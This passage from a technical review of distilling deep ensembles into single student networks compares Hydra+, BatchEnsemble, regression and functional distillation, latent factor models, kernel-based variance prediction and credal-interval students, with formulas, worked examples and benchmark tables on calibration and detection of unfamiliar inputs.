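$L_1$ trains every head on the true labels. $L_2$ matches the heads' average prediction to the teacher's, and $L_3$ matches each head to its own ensemble member, as in the original Hydra. The new term, $L_4$, measures the cosine similarity in each layer between a head's weights and the average of all the heads' weights. Minimising it pushes the heads' weights in different directions. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ balance the terms.

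With a 20-member teacher on CIFAR-10, Hydra+ had an ECE of 3.7%, compared with 4.8% for Hydra, 9.7% for a Dirichlet student and 4.6% for the teacher. Hydra+ needed 37% of the teacher's operations and 34% of its parameters. Hydra+ and Hydra had almost the same error rates, at 11.5% and 11.4%. This comparison may understate the original Hydra's performance, because Ferianc and Rodrigues trained it without the two-phase start.

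The Hydra+ paper also compares the models' uncertainty on test images that were brightened, rotated or shifted. The histograms of uncertainty across the test set were closer to the teacher's for Hydra+ than for Hydra. But two models can have the same histogram while being uncertain about different images, so this doesn't show that Hydra+ is uncertain about the same images as the teacher.

$L_4$ doesn't depend on the teacher, so it would push the heads apart even if the members agreed perfectly. In the toy problems, most of the student's epistemic uncertainty came from this term, although the best results also needed $L_3$. The amount of disagreement thus depends partly on $\lambda$, which Ferianc and Rodrigues tuned by hand. They acknowledge that different weights don't guarantee different outputs. A student trained this way needs testing on unfamiliar images, input by input, before anyone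 treats its disagreement as a copy of the teacher's.

Hydra+ can save computation by using fewer heads than ensemble members and assigning several members to each head. A head with several members learns their average, so any disagreement among them is lost. On CIFAR-10, reducing the heads from 20 to 5 lowered the error rate slightly, to 11.3%, but raised the ECE from 3.7% to 6.5%. The student's uncertainties also matched the teacher's less well.

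Ferianc and Rodrigues also found that when the teacher ensemble had only about five members, the students captured barely any of its uncertainty in any of the settings tested. Deep ensembles usually have five members, so this is a serious limitation if it holds more generally, but the paper describes work in progress and gives no figures for this result.

### Small differences in every layer

Another design lets the members differ throughout the network but keeps each difference small. Yeming Wen, Dustin Tran and Jimmy Ba introduced it in 2020 as BatchEnsemble. The members share a weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $m$ has two vectors of its own, $r_m$ and $s_m$. Its weights are

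$$W_m = W\circ r_m s_m^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. Each shared weight is multiplied by one number for its row and another for its column. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers.

Each member of a BatchEnsemble student is trained to imitate one member of the teacher. This saves memory but little computation, because the members' features differ from the first layer on, so each member needs its own run through the network. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured 0.288 milliseconds per image for such a student with four members running in parallel, compared with 0.390 for the teacher and 0.107 for a single network, in *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation*.

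A version called LatentBE avoids this by merging the members after training. Training starts with every entry of $r_m$ and $s_m$ equal to 1 and keeps them close to 1, so that the members stay similar enough to combine. Averaging the matrices $r_m s_m^{\top}$ and multiplying $W$ by the result then leaves one ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 this network had an accuracy of 79.5% and an NLL of 0.99, compared with 79.1% and 1.04 for a mean-distilled student. Training on images altered to increase disagreement among the teacher's members improved it further.

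But after the averaging, LatentBE has only one output and therefore no disagreement to measure, so it can provide only total entropy, like any mean-distilled student. It improves the training of a single network but does not keep the ensemble's spread.

BatchEnsemble keeps separate members, but they may hardly differ. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10 labels and measured its members' disagreement by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closely related to mutual information. The divergence was 0.002 for BatchEnsemble and 0.037 for a deep ensemble on familiar images, and 0.010 and 0.277 respectively on SVHN digits. The AUROC for detecting those digits was 88.8% for BatchEnsemble, 89.3% for a single network and 92.4% for the deep ensemble.

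The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better results than Zamyatin and colleagues, who used smaller networks and shorter training. They also trained every member on the same labels. Distillation gives each member its own target, so a distilled BatchEnsemble could keep more disagreement, but only if the teacher's members disagree on the transfer set.

### Choosing between heads and a Dirichlet

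Heads are most useful when the pattern of disagreement matters and the teacher has few members and few classes. If the members split between cat and dog, two heads can reproduce that split exactly, while a Dirichlet only approximates it. Unlike a Dirichlet, heads can also predict numeric values instead of class probabilities.

The Hydra loss is also easier to minimise when there are many classes. Its gradients have the same form as those in mean distillation, which avoids the problem that stopped the Dirichlet likelihood loss from converging on large tasks.

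The heads need more memory and computation as the number of members or classes grows. An output layer that turns 1,024 features into scores for 40,000 tokens has about 41 million weights. Ten heads would need 410 million in their output layers alone, and each would compute 40,000 scores at every position in a text. The Dirichlet students of Ryabinin and colleagues needed only one output layer for ten members. For large vocabularies or large ensembles, a Dirichlet student needs much less memory and computation, although the disagreement it predicts needs the same testing on unfamiliar inputs.

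## Distilling regression ensembles and learned dynamics models

Many networks predict numbers instead of classes, such as the distance to each point in a photograph or the next position of a robot arm. A Dirichlet student can't imitate an ensemble of these networks, because a Dirichlet distribution describes only class probabilities. Researchers have designed other outputs that match the spread of the members' numeric predictions at each input. But a correct spread at each input is not enough for models that predict many steps ahead by feeding their own predictions back in.

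### Measuring disagreement between numbers

Each member of a regression ensemble usually outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, which together describe a normal distribution over the answer. If $\bar\mu$ is the average of the members' means, the variance split of Depeweg and colleagues is

$$\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} .$$

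Suppose two members predict tomorrow's temperature in degrees.

| Members' means | Members' variances | Epistemic part | Aleatoric part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 18 and 22 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

In the top row, the members agree that the temperature is hard to predict. In the bottom row, each member fairly confidently predicts a different temperature. A student that outputs a single normal distribution can't keep this difference, because its distillation loss is lowest at a mean of 20 and a variance of 5 in both cases. This approach, which Lindqvist and colleagues call mixture distillation, is the regression counterpart of mean distillation.

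Variance is more practical than mutual information here, because the entropy of a mixture of normal distributions has no simple formula. However, Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020) point out in *Regression Prior Networks* that variance has the drawback of depending on the scale of the predictions. A model that estimates depth from photographs will tend to have a larger variance for a landscape than for a desk, because the distances are larger. An alarm with one variance threshold for all images would therefore respond partly to distance.

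### Outputting the spread at each input

The framework of Lindqvist and colleagues trains the student to predict the distribution of the ensemble members' outputs. In their regression experiments, each member outputs a mean, $z_1$, and a second number, $z_2$, from which the variance is computed as $\ln(1+e^{z_2})$ to keep it positive. The student predicts a normal distribution for each of these numbers, so it needs four outputs. Training maximizes the likelihood of the members' values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ under these distributions. The student's variance for $z_1$ is its epistemic uncertainty, and the average of $\ln(1+e^{z_2})$ over draws of $z_2$ is its aleatoric uncertainty.

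The toy problem was a noisy sine curve. Ten small networks learned it from 1,000 points between −3 and 3, and the student reproduced both kinds of uncertainty between −5 and 5. The student's transfer set covered that whole range. The result therefore shows that the student can learn the ensemble's disagreement outside the range the ensemble was trained on, but not that it can extrapolate that disagreement beyond its own transfer set.

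On five standard regression datasets, the student's typical error was close to the ensemble's on four and about 20% higher on the fifth. Its negative log-likelihood was worse on all five, for example 3.67 against the ensemble's 3.10 on data from a power plant. Lindqvist and colleagues also tested whether discarding the most uncertain predictions removed the largest errors, and the student did somewhat worse than the ensemble on four of the five datasets.

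*Regression Prior Networks* uses the Normal-Wishart distribution, which is a distribution over normal distributions in the same way that a Dirichlet is a distribution over class probabilities. For a single numeric answer, the student outputs four numbers, $m$, $L$, $\kappa$ and $\nu$. A draw has two steps. The first picks a precision $\lambda$, which is one divided by the noise variance, from a distribution set by $L$ and $\nu$. The second picks a mean from a normal distribution centred on $m$ with variance $1/(\kappa\lambda)$. The two uncertainties have exact formulas when $\nu>2$:

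$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{1}{L(\nu-2)},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{1}{\kappa}\times\text{aleatoric}.$$

So $\kappa$ sets the ratio of aleatoric to epistemic variance. For the members that predicted 18 and 22, each with a variance of 1, the best fit has $m=20$ and $\kappa=0.25$, which correctly gives an epistemic variance of 4.

The single $\kappa$ is a limitation when one distribution covers several answers. Suppose the same two members also predict humidity, both with a noise variance of 1 and exactly the same mean humidity. Their epistemic variance is 4 for temperature and 0 for humidity. The best-fitting Normal-Wishart has $\kappa=0.5$ and gives both answers an epistemic variance of 2. A Dirichlet's single total concentration causes a similar problem. Giving each answer its own distribution avoids this, but then the student can't represent any connection between the answers.

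Malinin and colleagues train the student by maximising the likelihood of the members' means and precisions, again using temperature annealing to make this easier. At temperature $T$, they move each member's prediction towards the ensemble average, keeping a weight of $2/(T+1)$ on the original prediction. At $T=10$, predictions of 18 and 22 become about 19.6 and 20.4. The student therefore learns the average first and the spread later, as the temperature falls to 1. They report that the student is competitive with ensembles on standard regression datasets and two depth-estimation tasks.

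### Why a dynamics model needs more than this

A dynamics model predicts a system's next state from an action and the current state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. A planner uses the model to simulate many possible sequences of actions, feeding each predicted state back in with the next action. Each simulated sequence is called a rollout.

Ensembles are common in learned dynamics models because a planner will otherwise exploit the errors of a single network. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) found that ensembles of networks that predict a distribution significantly outperformed a single network on every system except cartpole, a cart that balances a pole. The computation needed for training and planning grew linearly with the number of members, which makes distillation attractive.

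A student can match the ensemble perfectly at every input and still get rollouts wrong. Suppose a system's state is a single number that starts at 1. Half the members predict that the state is multiplied by 1.1 at every step, and half predict that it is multiplied by 0.9. After ten steps, a rollout that follows the same member throughout ends at either $1.1^{10}=2.59$ or $0.9^{10}=0.35$, which gives a standard deviation of 1.12. If the planner instead picks a member at random at every step, high and low predictions partly cancel, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{1.01^{10}-1}=0.32$.

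| Steps | Standard deviation, one member throughout | Standard deviation, new member at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 3.30 | 0.47 |

The student in this example outputs the correct mean, $x$, and the correct standard deviation, $0.1x$, at any state $x$. A planner that samples each next state from this output gets a standard deviation of 0.32 after ten steps. Better training can't change that, because the student's output doesn't include the information that the member with the higher prediction at state 1 also has the higher prediction at state 1.1.

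The members represent different guesses about a fixed law, and each guess stays right or wrong for the whole rollout. Picking a new member at every step treats this epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. The smaller figure that results would be right if the growth factor varied at random from step to step.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) compares two ways of simulating rollouts with an ensemble. Its method, PETS, trains five networks on resampled data, and each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state. The planner simulates 20 rollouts for each candidate sequence of actions. One version, TS1, picks a new member for each rollout at every step, while the other, TS∞, uses the same member for the whole rollout. The planner carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans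 again from the new state.

TS∞ also lets us separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty after many steps. The variance among rollouts that follow the same member is aleatoric, and the variance between the averages for different members is epistemic. TS1 doesn't allow this separation because its rollouts can't be grouped by member.

In the PETS experiments, however, how the model was run made only a minor difference to the rewards. The choice of model mattered more, and ensembles of networks that output distributions did best on every task except cartpole. On a simulated running robot, PETS needed 8 times less data than one leading method that doesn't learn a dynamics model and 125 times less than another. So redrawing the ensemble member may be good enough for control when the planner replans at every step. But a safety check that relies on the predicted spread after many steps needs that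 spread to be accurate, which the rewards don't measure.

Newer work often discards the connection between steps too. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) reports that the member is typically redrawn at each step. The planner in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) replaces the ensemble's prediction at each step with one normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. A perfect per-input student would provide the same distribution. An understated spread could matter more for methods such as the one in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which restricts rollouts to states where the model's uncertainty is low enough.

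Chua and colleagues note that a network trained to output a variance can output arbitrary values for inputs unlike its training data. A regression student's epistemic variance is also a network output, so it can be arbitrary too for inputs unlike those in the transfer set.

### One noise draw for one function

To give correct rollouts, a student has to reproduce the ensemble members as whole functions. In *Functional Ensemble Distillation*, Penso, Achituve and Fetaya (2022) do this by giving the student a random noise vector $\epsilon$ as a second input. For a fixed $\epsilon$, the student is a single function of $x$ that plays the role of one ensemble member. A planner could draw $\epsilon$ once at the start of a rollout and keep it to the end.

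The loss has to compare functions too. For each member, Penso and colleagues join its predictions on a whole batch of inputs into one long vector $p_i$, and they do the same for each noise draw to get a vector $q_i$. They then compare the two sets of vectors using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far apart two distributions are from samples alone:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\big[k(p_i,p_j)+k(q_i,q_j)-2k(p_i,q_j)\big].$$

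The kernel $k$ measures similarity and is large for vectors that are close together. In the growth example, a batch with states 1 and 2 gives the vectors (1.1, 2.2) and (0.9, 1.8). A student that produced (1.1, 1.8) and (0.9, 2.2) would have the right spread at each state, but its loss would be above zero because the pairs are wrong. Penalizing the wrong pairs requires a kernel that falls off with distance. With a plain dot product as the kernel, the formula reduces to the distance between the averages, which the spread does not affect.

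Penso and colleagues distilled 120 image classifiers, sampled from an approximate Bayesian posterior, into a student about the size of one of them. They trained the student on blends of pairs of training images because the classifiers agreed too closely on the originals. Most of the student's computation runs in parallel for different noise draws, so 35 draws take only about twice as long as one. The table gives diversity as the percentage of test images on which two classifiers, or two noise draws, chose different labels.

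| Dataset | Accuracy, teacher | Accuracy, student | Different labels, teacher | Different labels, student | Different labels, Hydra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 13.9 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 28.0 | 12.2 | 6.2 |

The student kept most of the teacher's accuracy but less than half of its disagreement. On STL-10, which has only 500 labelled images per class, it kept less than a quarter, which was less than Hydra kept. Yet the student was better calibrated than the teacher on two datasets, with an ECE of 0.7% against 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and 1.6% against 3.1% on CIFAR-100. ECE therefore did not reflect the loss of disagreement, even on familiar images.

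When the unfamiliar images were SVHN digits, the student's mutual information was generally better at detecting them than the other students'. Penso and colleagues cite planning for self-driving cars as a reason to model how predictions at different inputs vary together, but they tested the method only on image classification. They also found that a student with too little noise becomes nearly deterministic, which would make a dynamics model's rollouts almost identical.

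### The deep latent factor model

Park and colleagues give the noise a simpler role. Their deep latent factor model describes a randomly chosen member as

$$f(x)=\mu(x)+\Phi(x)^\top z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I_q).$$

One student network outputs the average prediction $\mu(x)$ and $q$ further numbers $\Phi(x)$, called factor loadings. A sampled prediction is $\mu(x) + \Phi(x)^\top z$, where $z$ is a vector of $q$ random numbers. Because $z$ doesn't depend on $x$, drawing it once fixes a whole function. The variance at $x$ is $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x)$, and the covariance between the predictions at $x$ and $x'$ is $\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(x')$.

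The growth example needs only one factor, with $\mu(x)=x$ and $\Phi(x)=0.1x$. Setting $z$ to 1 multiplies $x$ by 1.1 at each step, and setting it to −1 multiplies $x$ by 0.9. But the model draws $z$ from a normal distribution, so it also produces members that the teacher doesn't have. A draw of 2 multiplies $x$ by 1.2 per step, which leads to 6.19 after ten steps. The standard deviation after ten steps is therefore 1.67, which is higher than the teacher's 1.12 but closer to it than the 0.32 of a student that treats each step separately. Loadings can also be negative, so the model can represent members whose order switches from one input to another.

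Training has to find the network's weights without knowing which $z$ belongs to which member. Park and colleagues use expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for models with hidden quantities. They assume that each member's predictions on the transfer set equal the formula above plus a little noise with variance $\sigma_f^2$, and then repeat two steps:

1. With the network held fixed, they calculate which values of $z$ are likely for each member. If the rows of $\Phi$ are the loadings at the transfer inputs, the covariance of $z$ is $V=(I+\Phi^\top\Phi/\sigma_f^2)^{-1}$ and its mean for member $i$ is $V\Phi^\top(f_i-\mu)/\sigma_f^2$.
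2. They adjust the network's weights and $\sigma_f^2$ by gradient steps that make the members' predictions more likely, averaging over those values of $z$.

Suppose the growth model has $\sigma_f=0.05$ and the transfer set has only the state 1. A member that predicts 1.1 there gets an estimated $z$ of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.45. With ten such observations, the estimate would be 0.98 and the standard deviation 0.16. EM can converge to a poor solution, so Park and colleagues first train the network while fitting a $z$ for each member directly, with a penalty that keeps the fitted values close to a normal distribution.

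This model is closely related to Hydra, with loadings that are like Hydra's shared body and a $z$ for each member that is like the weights of that member's head. Hydra fits each head's weights as constants, which statisticians call fixed effects. The latent factor model treats the $z$ values as random draws from a population of possible members and averages over them during training. Park and colleagues argue that fitting random quantities as fixed effects often causes bias. Treating the weights as fixed also limits Hydra to reproducing the members it was trained on, while the latent factor model can generate new ones.

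The tests used six standard regression datasets, a teacher of 50 networks and a student with ten factors. Of the four kinds of student, this one had the lowest typical error on all six datasets and the best likelihood on four. It was also the smallest, with 1,862 parameters on the Boston housing data, compared with 6,650 for Hydra and 90,000 for the teacher.

The next table shows how often the models' 95% intervals contained the true answer. "Separate students" are 50 small networks that share no weights, each trained on one ensemble member. A good student's rate should be close to the teacher's.

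| Dataset | Teacher | Separate students | Hydra | Latent factor model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 96.1% | 94.1% | 90.0% | 92.4% |
| Concrete | 95.2% | 94.3% | 91.0% | 92.9% |
| Energy | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Wine | 97.5% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.8% |
| Power plant | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.8% | 97.1% |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 96.1% | 96.5% | 94.1% | 97.6% |

The latent factor model was closer to the teacher than Hydra was on every dataset. It was the closest of all on three datasets, and the separate students were closest on the other three, including the two where Hydra did worst. Sharing weights therefore seems to lose some spread, and random factors seem to restore part of it. The separate students had about 24 times as many parameters on the housing data.

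On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the latent factor model had the best likelihood and accuracy of all the students, with accuracies of 93.4% and 79.7% respectively. But the Dirichlet student trained with the loss of Ryabinin and colleagues had a lower ECE on both datasets, and the latent factor model's ECE on CIFAR-100, 9.5%, was almost seven times the teacher's. Park and colleagues also distilled four fine-tuned language models into a smaller one for three yes-or-no tasks. On deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the latent factor model's ECE was 9.7%, compared with 23.3% for Hydra and 17.7% for the teacher. On recognising paraphrases, the separate students did slightly better.

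None of these tests measures detection of unfamiliar inputs. One experiment changes the distribution by swapping the labels of CIFAR-10 images and retraining the last part of the model, but the images are still familiar. A theorem in the paper bounds the student's error, but the bound grows with distance from the transfer set. The regression version also assumes the same amount of noise at every input, which is a poor fit for a robot whose movements are harder to predict when its foot touches the ground.

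### Predicting an ensemble's variance without training one

The variance of a deep ensemble comes from random initial weights, and for very wide networks one can calculate it in advance. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train a single network to predict an ensemble's variance without training the ensemble.

Their starting point is the neural tangent kernel, $\Theta(x,x')$, which measures how much a training step on input $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$. For infinitely wide networks this kernel stays constant during training. With a correction to the initial outputs that works much like a randomised prior function, the variance of an infinite ensemble trained on inputs $X$ is

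$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\Theta(x,x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is the amount that training removes. Suppose there is one training input, its similarity to $x$ is 0.6, and each input has a similarity of 1 to itself. The variance is then $1-0.6\times0.6=0.64$. It would be 0 if the two inputs were identical and 1 if they had a similarity of 0.

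Inverting the matrix $\Theta(X,X)$ is impractical for large datasets, but ordinary training can replace the inversion because the second term is also the prediction that a wide network makes at $x$ after training with the similarities $\Theta(X,x)$ as labels. Training a separate network for each new $x$ would be impractical too, so Zanger and colleagues train one network with a second input that specifies which similarities to predict. At test time, they use $x$ for both inputs and subtract the output from $\Theta(x,x)$.

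They tested this on four sets of small greyscale images, training on one set and detecting images from the others or altered images from the same set. The network's average AUROC was 96.6%, compared with 94.0% for an ensemble of 15 networks and 92.3% for an ensemble of three. Adding altered training images as second inputs raised the network's average to 98.2%. The network can outperform the ensembles whose variance it is meant to predict because its target is an idealised infinite ensemble, which a small trained ensemble only approximates.

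The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and a single test input known in advance. The variance it gives depends on the training inputs but not their labels. In effect, the method measures how far an input is from the training data, as measured by the kernel. This is useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but it can't reproduce the disagreement of a particular trained ensemble.

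Random network distillation is a simpler method with a similar basis but no ensemble teacher. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another, untrained network with random weights, using the training inputs. The copying error is small near those inputs and usually larger elsewhere. In the greyscale experiments, this error had an AUROC of 94.4%, about the same as the ensemble of 15.

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two are so similar. It proves that for infinitely wide networks, half the expected squared copying error equals the variance of a deep ensemble. The half is needed because the error is the difference between two random networks, and each contributes its own variance. One statement of the result in the paper omits this factor, but the factor doesn't affect how the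 errors rank inputs. With $K$ outputs on one shared body, half the average squared error has the same distribution as the variance measured from $K+1$ separate networks.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a shared body limits disagreement, but at infinite width the body's features don't change during training, and the outputs behave as if they came from independent networks. Real networks do learn features, and the paper doesn't establish whether the result holds for them. In its experiment, which used ten training points in three dimensions, the gap between the error and the ensemble variance shrank as the networks got wider.

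The paper also changes the random target so that, again at infinite width, each output's error becomes a random draw from an exact Bayesian posterior. Adding one such error to the average prediction gives one complete function, which a planner could in principle use throughout a rollout, as it could use one member of an ensemble.

### No test found on unfamiliar states

A limited literature search found no experiment that distils an ensemble of dynamics models, or of image-based ones called world models, and then tests the student on unfamiliar states. Such an experiment may exist, but the main papers on regression and functional distillation don't include one.

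The closest evidence comes from the 2025 paper by Zanger and colleagues, who used their method's predicted variance to reward an agent for exploring a 3D maze. Of the methods they compared, only theirs found the goal in every run of all three versions of the maze. The agent kept meeting new states, so the predicted variance must have been informative about at least some of them. But the agent had no dynamics model to roll out, and Zanger and colleagues leave model-based uses to future work. Singh's five-headed robot model does make long rollouts, but it learned from recorded movements rather than from an ensemble.

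Anyone who distils a dynamics ensemble today would therefore have to run this test themselves. They would roll out each teacher member separately from unfamiliar states and compare the spread after many steps with the student's. A comparison after one step would miss the error in the growth example, because both ways of running the model give 0.10 at that point.

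## Distilling into probability intervals

A student for classification can also output a range of probabilities for each class, such as 0.5 to 0.7 for "cat". The ranges come from the ensemble's members, so they are wider where the members disagree more. Only the student's last layer has to change, so running the network takes almost no extra computation.

### Sets of plausible predictions

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that are all plausible given the evidence. It is convex, which means that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. With a lower bound $\underline p_k$ and an upper bound $\overline p_k$ for each class, it is

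$$\mathbb{Q}=\Big\{p:\ \underline p_k\le p_k\le\overline p_k \text{ for every } k,\ \ \sum_k p_k=1\Big\}.$$

A Dirichlet distribution makes some class-probability vectors more likely than others. A credal set only separates the plausible vectors from the rest.

Some researchers prefer intervals because an ensemble provides little evidence. In *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024) point out that most ensembles have at most about five members, and that averaging can hide a minority that is right. In their example, three forecasters give probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 for rain, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 for sun, and 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2 for cloud. Averaging makes the three outcomes look almost equally likely, but the range for rain, 0.1 to 0.7, shows how much the forecasters disagree.

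Sets of probabilities also suit cautious decisions. Suppose the members' average probability that a patient has a disease is 0.15, with a range from 0.05 to 0.4. Treatment carries a loss of 20 units, and leaving the disease untreated carries a loss of 100. The expected loss from not treating is 15 using the average but 40 using the upper bound, so a doctor guarding against the worst plausible case would treat. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, combine this worst-case rule with extra weight on the largest losses. They report that the combination avoided catastrophic decisions with little reduction in average performance.

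Another advantage is that every class has its own interval. In the earlier example of two members that disagree only about cat and dog, the best-fitting Dirichlet gave the eight other classes together 29% of the average prediction. The intervals match the members' outputs, with a range of 0.10 to 0.89 for both cat and dog and exactly 0.00125 for each of the other classes.

But the bounds are not confidence limits. A sixth network trained in the same way as the first five would give a class a probability outside their range about one time in three, because each of the six has a one-in-six chance of giving the highest probability and the same chance of giving the lowest. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) checked how often credal sets contain the true class probabilities, which they estimated from the labels of many human annotators. Sets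 built from an ensemble's minimum and maximum had low coverage.

It is also unclear whether sets are generally better than distributions. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many methods on ImageNet. Both set-based and distribution-based methods were among the best at detecting unfamiliar images and at deciding which predictions to withhold. For the second task, the researchers suggest that how the ensemble is built matters more than how its uncertainty is represented.

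### From members to intervals

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, introduced a student that learns these intervals. For each training image, they take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class. They then choose a single prediction inside the intervals, called the intersection probability:

$$p^*_k=\underline p_k+\beta\,\Delta p_k,\qquad \Delta p_k=\overline p_k-\underline p_k,\qquad \beta=\frac{1-\sum_k\underline p_k}{\sum_k\Delta p_k}.$$

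Every class's probability moves the same fraction of the way along its interval, and the weight $\beta$ is the fraction that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The table shows an example with three ensemble members.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Member 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lower bound | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Upper bound | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
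| Interval length | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The lower bounds sum to 0.8 and the lengths to 0.4, so $\beta=(1-0.8)/0.4=0.5$. The prediction is close but not equal to the members' average of (0.6, 0.267, 0.133). In the weather example, $\beta$ is 0.375.

Searching the set for the vectors with the highest and lowest entropy gives the total uncertainty (the highest), the aleatoric part (the lowest) and the epistemic part (the difference). Here the highest-entropy vector is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), at 1.030 nats, and the lowest-entropy vector is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), at 0.802 nats. The difference is 0.228 nats, while the members' mutual information is 0.018 nats. These two scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly.

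The entropy gap and mutual information can also rank inputs differently, because a single outlying member can widen an interval. Suppose four members output (0.99, 0.01) and a fifth outputs (0.6, 0.4). Mutual information is only 0.12 nats, since it averages over the members and four of the five agree. The entropy gap is 0.62 nats, and it would be the same if one member output (0.99, 0.01) and the other four output (0.6, 0.4).

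The set also contains vectors that no mixture of the members could produce, such as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) in the three-member example. The smallest convex set around the members' outputs excludes them. In their 2026 work on members trained on hard examples, Wang and colleagues found that unfamiliar images were slightly easier to detect with the larger set. With five members trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against images of clothing was 95.1% for the larger set and 94.1% for the smaller. The larger set raised the uncertainty of unfamiliar images more than that of familiar ones.

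### The student and its loss

For $C$ classes the student has $2C+1$ outputs, which are the $C$ probabilities of the point prediction, the $C$ interval lengths, and $\beta$. In the three-class example, the seven targets are 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, then 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, then 0.5. A softmax makes the first group sum to 1, and a sigmoid keeps each of the other outputs between 0 and 1. With the subscript $S$ for the student, the loss for one image is

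$$-\sum_k p^*_k\ln p^*_{S,k}+\sum_k(\Delta p_k-\Delta p_{S,k})^2+(\beta-\beta_S)^2 .$$

The first term is ordinary distillation with the intersection probability in place of the average. The other two terms train the student to predict the intervals. At test time, the bounds are $p^*_S-\beta_S\Delta p_S$ and $p^*_S+(1-\beta_S)\Delta p_S$, cut off at 0 and 1.

Two features of the loss could make the copy less faithful. If the members agree exactly, all the interval lengths are zero and the formula for $\beta$ becomes 0/0. If they almost agree, as they usually do on training images, $\beta$ is a ratio of two tiny numbers and barely affects the bounds. The loss still penalises an error in $\beta$ as much as it does when the members disagree widely.

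The other feature is the temperature of 2.5, by which Wang and colleagues divide the members' logits before computing the intervals. This makes the lengths easier to learn. For example, if two members favour the same one of two classes by logit margins of 10 and 7, their probabilities for that class differ by 0.0009 at a temperature of 1 and by 0.039 at 2.5. Training also divides the student's class logits by 2.5, but not its length outputs, so the student learns the softened lengths directly. The published algorithm does not convert them back. If the class probabilities return to a temperature of 1 at test time, as is usual in distillation, the student's intervals will tend to be wider than its teacher's.

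### Results on CIFAR-10

In the main experiments, each teacher was an ensemble of five networks, either VGG16s trained from scratch or pretrained ResNet-50s. Wang and colleagues trained fifteen networks of each kind, drew fifteen different groups of five from them, and trained one student per group. The groups overlap, so the fifteen runs are not fully independent.

The table gives average results in percent. The two kinds of unfamiliar input are SVHN digits and CIFAR-10 test images with 15 types of corruption at five strengths. "Epistemic" means mutual information for the teacher and the entropy gap for the interval student.

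| Model | Accuracy | ECE | SVHN AUROC, epistemic | SVHN AUROC, total | Corrupted AUROC, epistemic | Corrupted AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VGG16** | | | | | | |
| Single network | 91.8 | 6.4 | – | 89.4 | – | 93.9 |
| Teacher | 93.5 | 1.5 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| Mean-distilled student | 92.2 | 6.9 | – | 91.1 | – | 94.7 |
| Interval student | 92.2 | 6.7 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
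| **ResNet-50** | | | | | | |
| Single network | 91.6 | 5.8 | – | 93.6 | – | 93.2 |
| Teacher | 93.4 | 1.3 | 89.5 | 94.9 | 87.8 | 94.1 |
| Mean-distilled student | 92.0 | 6.6 | – | 94.0 | – | 94.1 |
| Interval student | 91.8 | 6.3 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

Distillation preserved detection here but not calibration. With VGG16, the interval student's epistemic AUROC on SVHN was 3.6 points above the teacher's, but its ECE was more than four times the teacher's and slightly worse than a single network's. The students of Penso and colleagues showed the reverse pattern on CIFAR-10, where they were better calibrated than their teacher but kept less than half of its disagreement.

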